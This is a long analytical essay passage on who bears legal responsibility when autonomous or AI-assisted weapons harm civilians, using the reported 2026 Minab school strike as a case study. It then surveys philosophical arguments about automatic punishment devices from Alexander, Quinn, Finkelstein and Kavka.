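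3. Precautions: take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit the harm.

The protocol places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A court would not recognise a drone as doing either. If an officer sends a drone to destroy vans that move in a certain pattern, she must make the legal judgements herself, before the launch, for every van it might encounter.

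Proportionality is especially difficult for her, because a missile that would kill only the courier on an empty road could kill dozens of shoppers beside a market. Again, she can guard against this only by choosing where and when the drone may attack.

The protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If nobody is watching the drone's camera, nobody will notice that. An army should not be able to escape the duty by not watching, because the duty of constant care continues until the attack is over. Either someone has to watch the flight and be able to stop it, or the flight has to be so short that little can change.

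Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake about a target breaks the law. According to Just Security, the duty of distinction is objective, so the target must actually be military, but the United States accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. Under either view, failing to make a feasible check is a separate violation, so an army that attacks a school it sincerely believes is a barracks has still broken the law if it could easily have checked.

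### The crime of attacking civilians

Most violations of these duties are not crimes. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians, and there is a parallel crime for civilian objects such as schools. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. The accused directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was the civilian population, individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting, or a civilian object.
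3. The accused intended that person or thing to be the object of the attack.
4. The attack was connected with an armed conflict, and the accused knew the facts that made it one.

The crime requires intention but not a death, so a sniper who fires at a child and misses can be guilty. Under Article 30 of the Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". The ICC's appeals judges interpreted that phrase in 2014 as virtual certainty. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required intention, even if the mistake was unreasonable. An analyst who carelessly but honestly mistakes a delivery driver for a weapons courier therefore does not commit this crime.

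A reckless person, who knowingly takes a substantial and unjustified risk of harm, falls between the careless analyst and the murderous sniper. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness can be enough for a war crime. She cites the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought that a court could convict someone who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, even if the attacker did not want to kill any of them. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 *Galić* judgment that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The ICRC's study of customary law also includes recklessness. Kumar acknowledges that experts disagree. Just Security reaches the opposite conclusion about the Rome Statute, arguing that even gross negligence would not be enough.

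Much of this disagreement comes from reading different texts. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking civilians "wilfully", and the judges in *Galić*, a case about the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, were interpreting that word. The Rome Statute uses "intentionally" and adds the mental requirements of Article 30. *Galić* is therefore good authority on customary law but much weaker on what the ICC would decide. Kumar also relies on the tribunal's *Delalić* judgment, which supports her argument less because it dealt with prisoners in a camp, where the killers could see whom they were killing.

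The American military normally uses "willfully" to mean deliberately. After its aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, its investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But they concluded that no war crime had occurred, because the term is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. The court could try Americans for the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto. The dispute about recklessness is therefore more likely to matter in national courts and UN inquiries than at the ICC.

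### Launching a weapon that may make mistakes

An officer whose drone kills a delivery driver has launched an attack whose object was a civilian, although she meant to hit couriers. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show that she was virtually certain the drone would attack a civilian. Under *Galić*, the prosecutor would have to show only that she knew of a substantial risk of this and had no good reason to take it.

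Marta Bo, who coordinates research on disruptive technologies at the Asser Institute in The Hague, suggests how a prosecutor could prove what someone in this position was thinking. In the institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she explains that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intention, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent, and their result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk.

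Her reasoning also applies to the drone. Suppose the officer read a test report showing that one in five of the vans the drone attacks belongs to a tradesman, then sent it to a district with a flour mill during the morning deliveries. The officer could hardly deny accepting the risk of killing a delivery driver. If recklessness is enough for guilt, she could well be convicted. Under Article 30 she probably would not be, because a one-in-five chance that the victim will be a civilian is far from virtual certainty.

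If she had instead limited the drone to a road where the army had seen only couriers during a week of surveillance, a court could infer very little about her state of mind from the driver's death. By this reasoning, precautions are both a duty and evidence of what the person who launched the weapon was willing to accept.

Failing to verify a target shows that the accused accepted a risk only if they knew nobody had verified it. The inference is weaker if they thought somebody else had checked the target, and in a large headquarters many people may assume that the previous office did.

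The number of attacks also makes a difference. If each attack has a probability q of hitting a civilian by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in n attacks is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the figures are:

| Number of attacks | Probability of at least one mistaken attack on a civilian |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
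| 100 | about 63% |
| 500 | more than 99% |

An officer who launches one drone takes a 1% risk that it will target civilians, while a general who authorises 500 launches can be virtually certain that some of them will. A court would probably reject the argument that the general therefore has the knowledge that Article 30 requires and the officer does not. Every general who fights a long artillery campaign knows that some shells will kill civilians, and courts do not treat this knowledge alone as an intention to attack them. The prosecutor would still have to point to a particular attack that the general directed at civilians.

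The figures are more useful for proving recklessness. The general sees the error rate for the whole campaign and can order better testing, smaller search areas or fewer launches. If a court accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt, the people most at risk of conviction may be several ranks above whoever launched the weapon.

A prosecutor could also call the attack indiscriminate, meaning that the attacker did not direct it at a specific military objective or used a weapon that cannot be directed at one. This describes a drone with a very high error rate better than "attacking civilians" does. But the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime, so the charge would have to come from customary or national law.

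### Commanders

Command responsibility seems to be an easier way to hold senior officers liable. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. The rule was made for generals who let their troops murder prisoners and deliberately avoid finding out about it. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intention, so the rule seems to fit a commander who did not try to find out how often her drones selected the wrong targets.

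Command responsibility makes a commander liable only if her forces committed a crime. A drone has no intentions, so it cannot commit one. If the officer who launched it also lacked the state of mind that the crime requires, the doctrine fails, because nobody below the commander has committed a crime that she could have prevented or punished. A court could hardly solve this problem by calling the drone a subordinate, because the commander's duties include handing offenders over to prosecutors, who could not prosecute a drone.

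Command responsibility does apply when a human subordinate is guilty. If the officer recklessly launches the drone, her colonel can be liable for letting her do it, but only if recklessness is enough for the crime, which courts have not settled. The rule isn't needed against a commander who deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians, because she commits the crime herself, with the drone as her weapon.

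Courts also disagree about what a commander must have known. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard in the *Blaškić* case. They held that a commander is responsible only if information that put him on notice of the offences was actually available to him. The Rome Statute's standard for military commanders is deliberately broader. Even so, Malik and colleagues note, a system that acts at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm is done.

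In discussing Minab, Just Security applies the test that the Statute uses for civilian superiors, which requires that the commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The test for the generals in the chain of command is less strict, because it is enough that they "should have known". The case against them is therefore somewhat stronger than Just Security suggests, though it would still require a crime by someone below them.

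### States

State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties because it generally does not require anyone to identify a guilty person. A state commits an internationally wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations.

Attributing an attack to a state is simple when its army uses its own weapons. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which most governments and courts accept as a statement of the law, treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's conduct. Malik and colleagues conclude that this covers autonomous systems fielded by a military command. Attribution is harder if the state gives its drones to a militia. In its *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice held that a rebel force's violations were the state's own only if the state had effective control of the particular operation. Financing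 and equipping the rebels, and even selecting their targets, was not enough.

Whether a state has breached the law depends on the rule in question. Good faith may be an answer to a charge of violating the rule of distinction, at least on the American view, but the duty to take feasible precautions concerns what the armed forces could have done as an organisation. One office may know that a building has become a school while another, unaware of this, puts the building on a target list. Perhaps neither office did anything a court would punish, but the state still failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, because it had the necessary information and did not use it.

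Something close to this happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, reportedly because of an outdated map. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew should bear no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought the prosecutor should not pursue senior leaders, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The committee found nobody to prosecute, even though no artificial intelligence was involved. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

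A state that violates the law of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, and must investigate and prosecute suspected war crimes by its own forces. But these duties are hard to enforce. International courts need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and Kumar notes that the Pentagon prefers *ex gratia* payments, which it makes without admitting wrongdoing and which are not meant to meet international standards of compensation. This difficulty is one reason the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts".

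### How a school became a target

The school at Minab stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images reviewed by Human Rights Watch show that a wall separating the school from the rest of the base was built between February and September 2016. By the time of the attack, the school had painted walls, a sports field, its own entrances and a website with photographs of pupils in uniform. The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, during school hours in Iran, with between 170 and 264 students in the building, according to Just Security. Three hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room.

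The death toll is uncertain. Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, told the Human Rights Council in March that more than 168 people had died, according to UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 61* (2026). Kumar and the Asser Institute gave at least 175. Later counts are lower. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156 in early April. He counted 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Early reports described the victims as mostly girls, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the students. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

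Munitions experts matched fragments from the strike to the Tomahawk cruise missile, which, among the countries in the war, only the United States is known to use. A preliminary American military inquiry also found US forces likely responsible. The explanation of how the school became a target is less well supported, because most of it comes from unnamed officials who described the military's internal investigation to journalists, chiefly at The New York Times and Bloomberg.

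According to the officials, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still classified the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, used that data to produce the coordinates. Bloomberg's sources, whose account The New Indian Express summarised, said an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place.

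The officials also said that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the operation and that planners had to rush to assess more than 1,000 potential targets in days. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command had reduced its team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the Minab site.

### Maven and the reviewers

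To work at that speed, the military used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets in the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that such systems helped his staff process large amounts of information but that humans made the final decisions about what to strike and when.

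At Minab, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all helped review and approve the target. Confidence in its classification as a military site reportedly stayed high throughout.

If five reviewers all start from the same wrong record, the later reviews add very little protection. If each reviewer independently caught nine mistakes in ten, only one mistake in 100,000 would get past all five, but that calculation holds only if they rely on different information. When the record wrongly lists a building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a lawyer who is asked whether the army may attack such a facility will correctly answer that it may.

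How much Maven contributed is in dispute. In March, officials told reporters that an AI error was unlikely to have caused the strike, and Bo, relying on The New York Times, considered human error the key factor. She added that the wider campaign had used a version of Maven that ran on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, but that this attack had not necessarily involved it. Bloomberg later reported that the investigators had found over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some personnel had apparently expected Maven to detect outdated records, which would be a case of automation bias.

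Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that "the Bloomberg reporting is wrong" and that the likely cause was human error, though he also advised waiting for the final investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. Palantir has since built additional AI that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

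Relying too much on a program is itself a human error, so human error and over-reliance on AI are not really alternatives. Palantir's denial does not help the military much. If Maven was never supposed to detect outdated records, someone in the military had to, and apparently nobody did.

Sankar also claimed that one person could now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks, or 4,000 hours of work at 40 hours a week each. If he is right, the law should require more of an army that owns Maven, because the duty is to do everything *feasible* to verify a target. A small staff may not be able to check a recent satellite image of each of 1,000 sites in a few days, but not doing so is harder to excuse when software has saved them most of their other work. Bo argues that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks, so failing to configure them properly would itself violate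 the duty to take precautions.

### Whose recklessness?

The UN fact-finding mission published its findings on 17 September 2026 in report A/HRC/63/61. It had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. "Reasonable grounds" is a standard well below the proof a criminal court needs. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd, though Central Command had denied launching any strikes into that city.

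*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the mission found that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence. The mission found that the United States had directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It also said the Americans had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The summaries of Bloomberg's reporting do not mention this intelligence and attribute the mistake to the old classification. Both accounts could be true, but a tip about a commander would suggest that somebody had recently considered this specific building.

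The finding on precautions is convincing. An army that could see a sports field from orbit and attacked anyway did not do everything feasible. The finding of recklessness is harder to assess, because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, which only people can have. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right that confidence stayed high, the reviewers may not have been aware of any substantial risk, in which case they were negligent but not reckless. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may not have known that anyone would attack the site, so possibly no one person knew both that the site had changed and that it would be attacked.

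The people most likely to have been aware of the risk are those who set the pace of the campaign and decided how much checking it would include. They had no reason to think about Minab specifically, but they could expect some records to be out of date. If only one record in a thousand was wrong, and the errors were independent, an attack on 1,000 targets would have had about a 63% chance of including at least one wrong site. Nobody has published the real error rate. To prove that a particular general or official was reckless, a prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as a written warning about old records or a refused request for more time.

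Kumar argues for looking at that level. She points to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the offices that worked to limit civilian harm and his removal of senior military lawyers, and suggests that a pattern of recklessness may have made the attack possible. Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth partly on these grounds. In a more cautious joint statement in April, over 100 American experts on international law said that the strike had probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if there was evidence that those responsible had been reckless.

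Just Security recommends a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a civilian building. This charge fits what reportedly happened at Minab much better than a war crime does. But it treats the deaths of more than 100 children as a failure of record-keeping, and it covers only people in uniform, so neither Hegseth nor a Palantir engineer could face it. The prosecutor would still have to connect the failure to a particular person.

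### The American position

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Members of his administration said the United States would never deliberately target a school. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside the chain of command. In May, according to Shalev, Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, Trump said nobody had attacked the school on purpose. "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," he told reporters, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*.

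Even if all of this is true, the strike could still have been unlawful. The lack of intent to hit a school is a defence to the charge under the Rome Statute, but not to the charge that the military failed to check or to the claim for compensation. Shalev reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

In October, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been all but complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the congressional elections on 3 November. Those claims, too, came from unnamed sources, and a Pentagon official responded that the investigation was continuing, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days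 of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language. No report appears to have been published since the election, and no charges have been publicly announced.

### If a machine had selected the school

Suppose that an autonomous weapon had flown to Minab with the same old record in its memory, matched the building to a list of Revolutionary Guard facilities and fired, with no human choosing that building. The legal position would be roughly this:

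| Legal route | Would it be open? |
|---|---|
| War crime that requires intention or virtual certainty | Only against someone who used the weapon to hit civilians or was virtually certain that it would |
| War crime by recklessness | Yes, where a court accepts recklessness, against anyone who knew of a substantial risk and had no justification for taking it |
| Command responsibility | Not for the machine's act alone, but yes if a human subordinate committed a crime |
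| Dereliction of duty | Yes, against service members who neglected a required test or check |
| State responsibility | Yes, if the armed forces failed to take feasible precautions |

The first answer would be almost the same as for the real strike. On the facts reported so far, the people who approved the target did not intend to hit a school, so replacing them with an autonomous weapon would not rule out a war crimes prosecution that is otherwise possible. But it would remove the people whose job was to examine this building. At Minab, a court-martial could at least ask why the imagery specialist did not notice the sports field. With an autonomous weapon, it could ask only about the people who loaded the records, tested the weapon, chose the search area and launched it. Their duties would have to be specific enough for someone to prove a breach, and few armies have an interest in writing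 them that way.

There would also be fewer witnesses. Investigators could ask the people who handled the Minab target what they saw and believed. A weapon can leave only the records its designers built it to keep, so Bo recommends better logging of its decisions. Without those records, even the claim against the state could fail, because Iran would have to show what the American military could have checked, and the United States would hold the evidence.

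## Devices that punish on their own

Some devices harm people because of something they have done, or seem to have done. An electric fence shocks whoever climbs it, spikes at a car park exit burst the tyres of drivers who go the wrong way, and a government computer may cut a claimant's benefit after a missed appointment. An army that bombs a weapons store, by contrast, isn't punishing anyone, because it wants to destroy the weapons whoever owns them. Arguments about devices that punish are older than computers. In the 1820s, English judges had to decide who was responsible when a gun fired at trespassers while its owner was away. About 150 years later, several American philosophers imagined machines that would detect crimes and retaliate for them.

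### Can a machine punish?

In 1959 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a standard case of punishment, which has five features:

1. It involves pain or something else that people normally consider unpleasant.
2. It is for an offence against legal rules.
3. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
4. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
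5. The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

People can punish through machines, although the fourth feature seems to exclude this. If lightning kills a thief as he leaves the house, nobody has punished him. But people do many things intentionally through machines. Someone who posts a bomb kills intentionally, even though a postman delivers it and the victim opens it. In much the same way, a state that forbids trespassing on a railway and electrifies the fence has administered the shock, perhaps months before anyone feels it, and whoever set up the fence is the punisher.

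The third feature is harder to apply. A court that convicts an innocent man still punishes him, because the jury supposes that he is guilty. But if the fence shocks an electrician who came to repair it, nobody supposed that he in particular was guilty. At most, the state supposed that anyone who touched the fence would be a trespasser. Whether the shock counts as punishment is partly a matter of words, but the state has to justify it either way, and Hart himself warned against using the definition to avoid questions about justification.

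The philosopher Antony Duff requires more of punishment than Hart's definition does. In his view, a criminal trial calls the defendant to answer for a wrong, and punishment continues that exchange. Through it, the community tells her why it condemns what she did, and treats her as someone who can accept the criticism, dispute it or repent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* similarly describes punishment as condemning people as well as burdening them.

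A fence can burden people, and a sign on it could condemn them. Ryu and Sewell (2025) argue in *Punishing to Send a Message* that punishment is justified because it expresses a fitting message, and a legislature could presumably write that message in advance and leave a machine to deliver it. But the message has to fit the person who receives it. The electrician would have had a good answer if asked, and the fence had no way to ask him. On Duff's view, a device that harms people without a hearing is controlling them, as one might control cattle, rather than punishing them.

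A hearing after the punishment is better than none, but it comes too late for anyone the device has killed. If a device in a car park damages a driver's tyres, the owner can still listen to her excuse and buy her new ones.

### Alexander's satellite

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander would agree that some penalties are more like fences than like a court's condemnation, and he concludes in *The Doomsday Machine* (1980) that they can therefore be much harsher. Hart separated the question of why a society should punish at all from the questions of whom it should punish and how much (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Alexander is mainly concerned with how much. He distinguishes retribution, which gives people what they deserve, from prevention, which stops them from violating other people's rights. The principle of proportionality forbids punishing anyone beyond their culpability. Alexander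 thinks it limits retribution but not prevention, which he compares to locking a door.

He begins with the hanging of pickpockets in Victorian England, without claiming that it happened. Most people he asked thought it excessive. He then imagines a satellite that detects every crime and reads the offender's mind. If the offender knew that the act was a crime, had no excuse or justification and was not acting under duress or in the heat of passion, the satellite immediately disintegrates him with a ray. It does this for every offence, even deliberate overparking. Everyone knows about the satellite, the law forbids only clear violations of moral rights, and nobody can stop the ray once the satellite has detected a crime.

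It sounds monstrous, but Alexander tries to show that people already accept something with the same structure:

1. A burglar telephones a householder to say that he has a weak heart and that searching for hidden valuables may kill him. The householder may hide them anyway. Similarly, a castle's owner need not drain the moat because a trespasser has written to say that he can't swim.
2. In each case the wrongdoer knows of the danger, has no right to do what he is doing and goes ahead.
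3. The same is true of everyone whom the satellite kills.
4. So if the householder has not punished the burglar excessively, the satellite does not punish excessively either.
5. A court that imposes a harsh sentence under the same conditions differs from the satellite mainly in that human beings carry the sentence out. Unless that difference matters, the sentence need not be excessive.

Alexander tests whether several other differences matter. Most people he asked said a moat would be no less acceptable if a trespasser had a one-in-three chance of swimming across it. Delay doesn't seem to matter either, since the moat seems just as acceptable if it holds snakes whose venom takes a year to kill instead of crocodiles. It also doesn't matter whether the harm prevents the theft. An owner who puts a bomb inside a diamond and a warning on it could reasonably risk destroying the diamond along with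 the thief in order to deter thieves.

The two remaining conditions are that the person has no right to do the act that triggers the harm and had adequate notice of the harm. If both hold, Alexander argues, the crime is like a fair gamble. Adults may gamble away things they deserve to keep, and an offender who knew the odds and lost has no complaint, even if he loses far more than he deserved to. On this account, creating the threat is the morally decisive act, so the people who put the satellite into orbit have to justify doing so, but no one has to justify each death separately.

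Alexander accepts some startling consequences of his view. Suppose 500 sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn. The sheriff could carry them off one by one, with great effort. Instead he puts a machine gun on the roof, tells them that it will start spraying the lawn in five minutes, and leaves. Alexander thinks this is permissible. He adds that if so, the sheriff could conceivably fire the gun himself, and the town could make trespassing punishable by death.

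Anyone who thinks the sheriff would be a murderer has to say where the argument goes wrong. The most likely place is the comparison between the householder and the satellite. The householder took a sensible precaution by putting his valuables out of reach, and the burglar died because his own heart failed. The satellite's ray has no use except to kill people. A castle owner who stocks his moat with crocodiles is somewhere in between, and it isn't obvious that he may do so to protect a few spoons.

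Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, a reply to Alexander, located the difference in causation. He used a test from Hart and Tony Honoré that attributes a harm to the voluntary act closest to it. By this test, a thief who goes ahead and dies in a hazard has caused his own death, whereas a defender who stabs an attacker has caused the attacker's injury. If the sheriff fires the gun himself, he kills the sunbathers, but if a timer fires it, the last voluntary act may be their decision to stay on the grass. That result is odd, because a timer makes little difference to the responsibility of a sheriff who aimed the gun and knew when it would go off.

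Alan Goldman, whom Alexander quotes, denied that a warning can justify the harm. You may not assault people for saying things you think false, even if you warned them that you would, and a society may not cut off thieves' hands just because it announced that it would. Alexander answers that people have a right to speak, so the first example doesn't meet his conditions, and he dismisses the rest as assertion. But the example of the thieves does meet his conditions. Someone who is sure that cutting off their hands would be wrong has the same kind of evidence as Alexander has about the moat, a firm judgement about a case. In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell defends a version of the appeal to warnings but still finds it far from obvious how a warning helps to justify the harm.

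### Quinn's devices

Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, used automatic devices for a more moderate purpose. He wanted to show that ordinary punishments, such as confinement or the loss of property, do not violate the offender's rights. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to protect themselves against serious wrongs, and this includes a right to deter attackers by threatening them.
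2. They may therefore set up devices that give a warning and then harm anyone who attacks regardless, even if the harm comes too late to stop that attack.
3. The thing that needs justifying is the creation of the threat. If people had a right to create it, they need no further justification when the device carries it out.
4. People may do by hand what they may have a device do for them, so a society may punish.

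The third step is meant to avoid the familiar objection that punishing one person to frighten others treats him as a tool. The threat was addressed to the offender too, and he ignored it. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, disputes Quinn's handling of this objection but agrees that Quinn did not rest the justification on deterring other people.

Quinn's appeal to self-defence seems to rule out the machine gun on the lawn, but Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, doubts that it rules out enough. A woman may kill a man to stop him from raping her, but many people consider death too severe a punishment for rape. If the right to punish is as broad as the right to threaten, which is as broad as the right to self-defence, Quinn's view permits executing a rapist. More generally, Finkelstein worries that Quinn's view makes an otherwise wrongful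 act permissible merely because somebody threatened it first.

Finkelstein also criticizes the step from machines to people. An automatic device requires only one choice, made before the crime, when the threat can still prevent it, but a judge has to choose again after the crime, when it is too late to prevent it. She argues that Alexander and Quinn have therefore assumed away the hardest part of the problem, which is how to justify that second choice. Alexander partly admits this. He describes two objections to letting people carry out a disproportionate threat, says he is not prepared to deal with them, and observes that if they are sound, they are a reason to hand punishment over to machines.

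Finkelstein's criticism seriously weakens any defense of judges that relies on an argument about satellites. It does much less damage to what the two philosophers say about the satellites themselves, and it makes clear that the responsibility of the people who set them up rests entirely on that first choice, because the device leaves no second one. Sparrow thought that a commander might escape responsibility for what an autonomous weapon does, but nobody in this debate supposes that the satellite's makers could blame the satellite, since it does exactly what they designed it to do.

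### When the machine is wrong

Alexander's satellite never makes a mistake about guilt. He knows that real courts do, but argues that this is a reason to punish less, or not at all, rather than to match the penalty to the crime. Courts are as likely to convict the wrong person of petty theft as of murder, so in his view the risk of error is no greater a concern when the penalty for theft is death than when the penalty for murder is.

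That seems wrong, because the benefits differ even when the error rates are the same. Suppose the satellite kills one innocent person for every 1,000 crimes it prevents. If the crimes are murders, it saves about 1,000 lives for each innocent person it kills, which some people would accept. If they are parking offences, each of those deaths prevents only 1,000 minor offences. So a fallible device needs something like proportionality, even if a perfect one could do without it.

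The gamble also fails to justify harming the innocent. A man who doesn't intend to steal the diamond reads the warning on it and reasonably concludes that it doesn't apply to him. If a faulty sensor sets off the bomb as he walks past, he is harmed without ever having accepted the gamble. Alexander himself thinks that punishing people without regard to fault is especially problematic, since they have no notice that their act will trigger a penalty.

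In *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, Cogley (2017) answers similar criticisms from the philosopher David Boonin, who thinks that self-defence theories would permit punishing the innocent and cannot account for mitigating excuses. Cogley argues that a properly stated theory avoids both problems. Even if he is right about the theory, somebody has to build the exceptions into the device. The satellite spares a man who acted in the heat of passion only because its makers provided for that case, and it cannot impose a lesser punishment than disintegration.

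### Mercy and discretion

A person who can still stop a punishment can correct mistakes of fact, as when a guard sees that the intruder is a lost child. She can also recognise a case that the people who wrote the rule would have wanted to exempt. Alexander gives the example of speed bumps, which cannot do this and jolt a driver rushing a dying passenger to hospital as hard as one showing off. Finally, she can show mercy in the strict sense by letting a guilty person off.

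Better sensors can make some of the distinctions a guard would make. A camera could tell a child from an adult, perhaps more reliably than a frightened guard in the dark. Exempting the driver with the dying passenger is harder, because someone has to anticipate the exception or give the driver a way to explain herself. A speed bump can't respond to an explanation, but Alexander notes that a city might compensate her afterwards.

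Whether anyone has a claim to mercy depends on the theory of punishment. On one view, an offender who gets exactly what he deserves can't complain that an equally guilty person got less. Using a machine that never shows mercy would then wrong nobody, as long as its penalties are not too harsh. On a stricter view, letting one offender off is itself unfair to the others, so the machine's consistency is an advantage. Officials tend to forgive people they like. Alexander asks whether it could be just to treat one offender worse than another because the other is better liked, more productive or white, and a machine can punish without having any of that information.

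But when the penalty for overparking is death, the offender has a right to expect that somebody will stop it. He doesn't deserve to die, so the official who switches off the ray is preventing an injustice rather than doing him a kindness. The harsher the penalty relative to the offence, the more it matters that somebody can still stop it.

Alexander raises the problem himself, with the example of a castle owner who comes home to find a trespasser in the moat, under attack by crocodiles that a whistle would call off. The trespasser had fair warning, and Alexander asks whether the owner must blow the whistle. If he must, Alexander remarks, perhaps people have a great incentive to build machines they can't stop.

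The owner surely ought to blow the whistle, since it takes only one breath. Throwing it away that morning to avoid having to use it wouldn't improve his position. A person who deliberately makes himself unable to do his duty has little excuse, like one who deliberately avoids finding out what his duty is. The owner would need a good reason to give up the whistle, and the only plausible one is that trespassers would stay away if they knew he couldn't save them.

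### Kavka's paradoxes

Nuclear strategists had for years taken seriously the idea that a threat works better if the other side knows nobody can withdraw it. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) examines the moral implications by imagining a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail because of leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people and could no longer save anyone.

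Some invented figures show why he thought the intention could still be right. Say that an attack would kill 10 million people, that without the threat there is a 20% chance of one, and that with the threat the chance is 1%. Retaliation would kill another 10 million. Without the threat, the expected number of deaths is 2 million. With it, the figure is 1% of 20 million, or 200,000. Kavka assumed that when so much harm is at stake, and people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, one should choose the course with the best expected result, provided that it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He derived three paradoxes:

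1. It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
2. A rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
3. It can therefore be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself, so that she becomes someone who would retaliate.

The first paradox contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Critics of nuclear deterrence had relied on this principle. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan rejects the argument they based on it, but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

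A defender can use a machine to get round the second and third paradoxes. Kavka notes that she can hand control to a "retaliation-agent", which may be a vengeful person, a future self or a machine programmed to respond automatically. With a machine, she need not become vengeful herself. She only has to build it while doing so can still prevent the attack. But if the retaliation came, it would be just as terrible, and she would have arranged it. Even if she made the best choice open to her and deserves no blame, she would still owe the survivors an explanation.

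The machine also adds the risk of a false alarm. In the invented example, an 18% chance of firing by mistake would cancel out the benefit of deterrence, even if the other side never fired back. If the other side did fire back and killed another 10 million, a 9% chance would be enough. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, a reply to Kavka, David Lewis points out that forming a deterrent intention might be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky.

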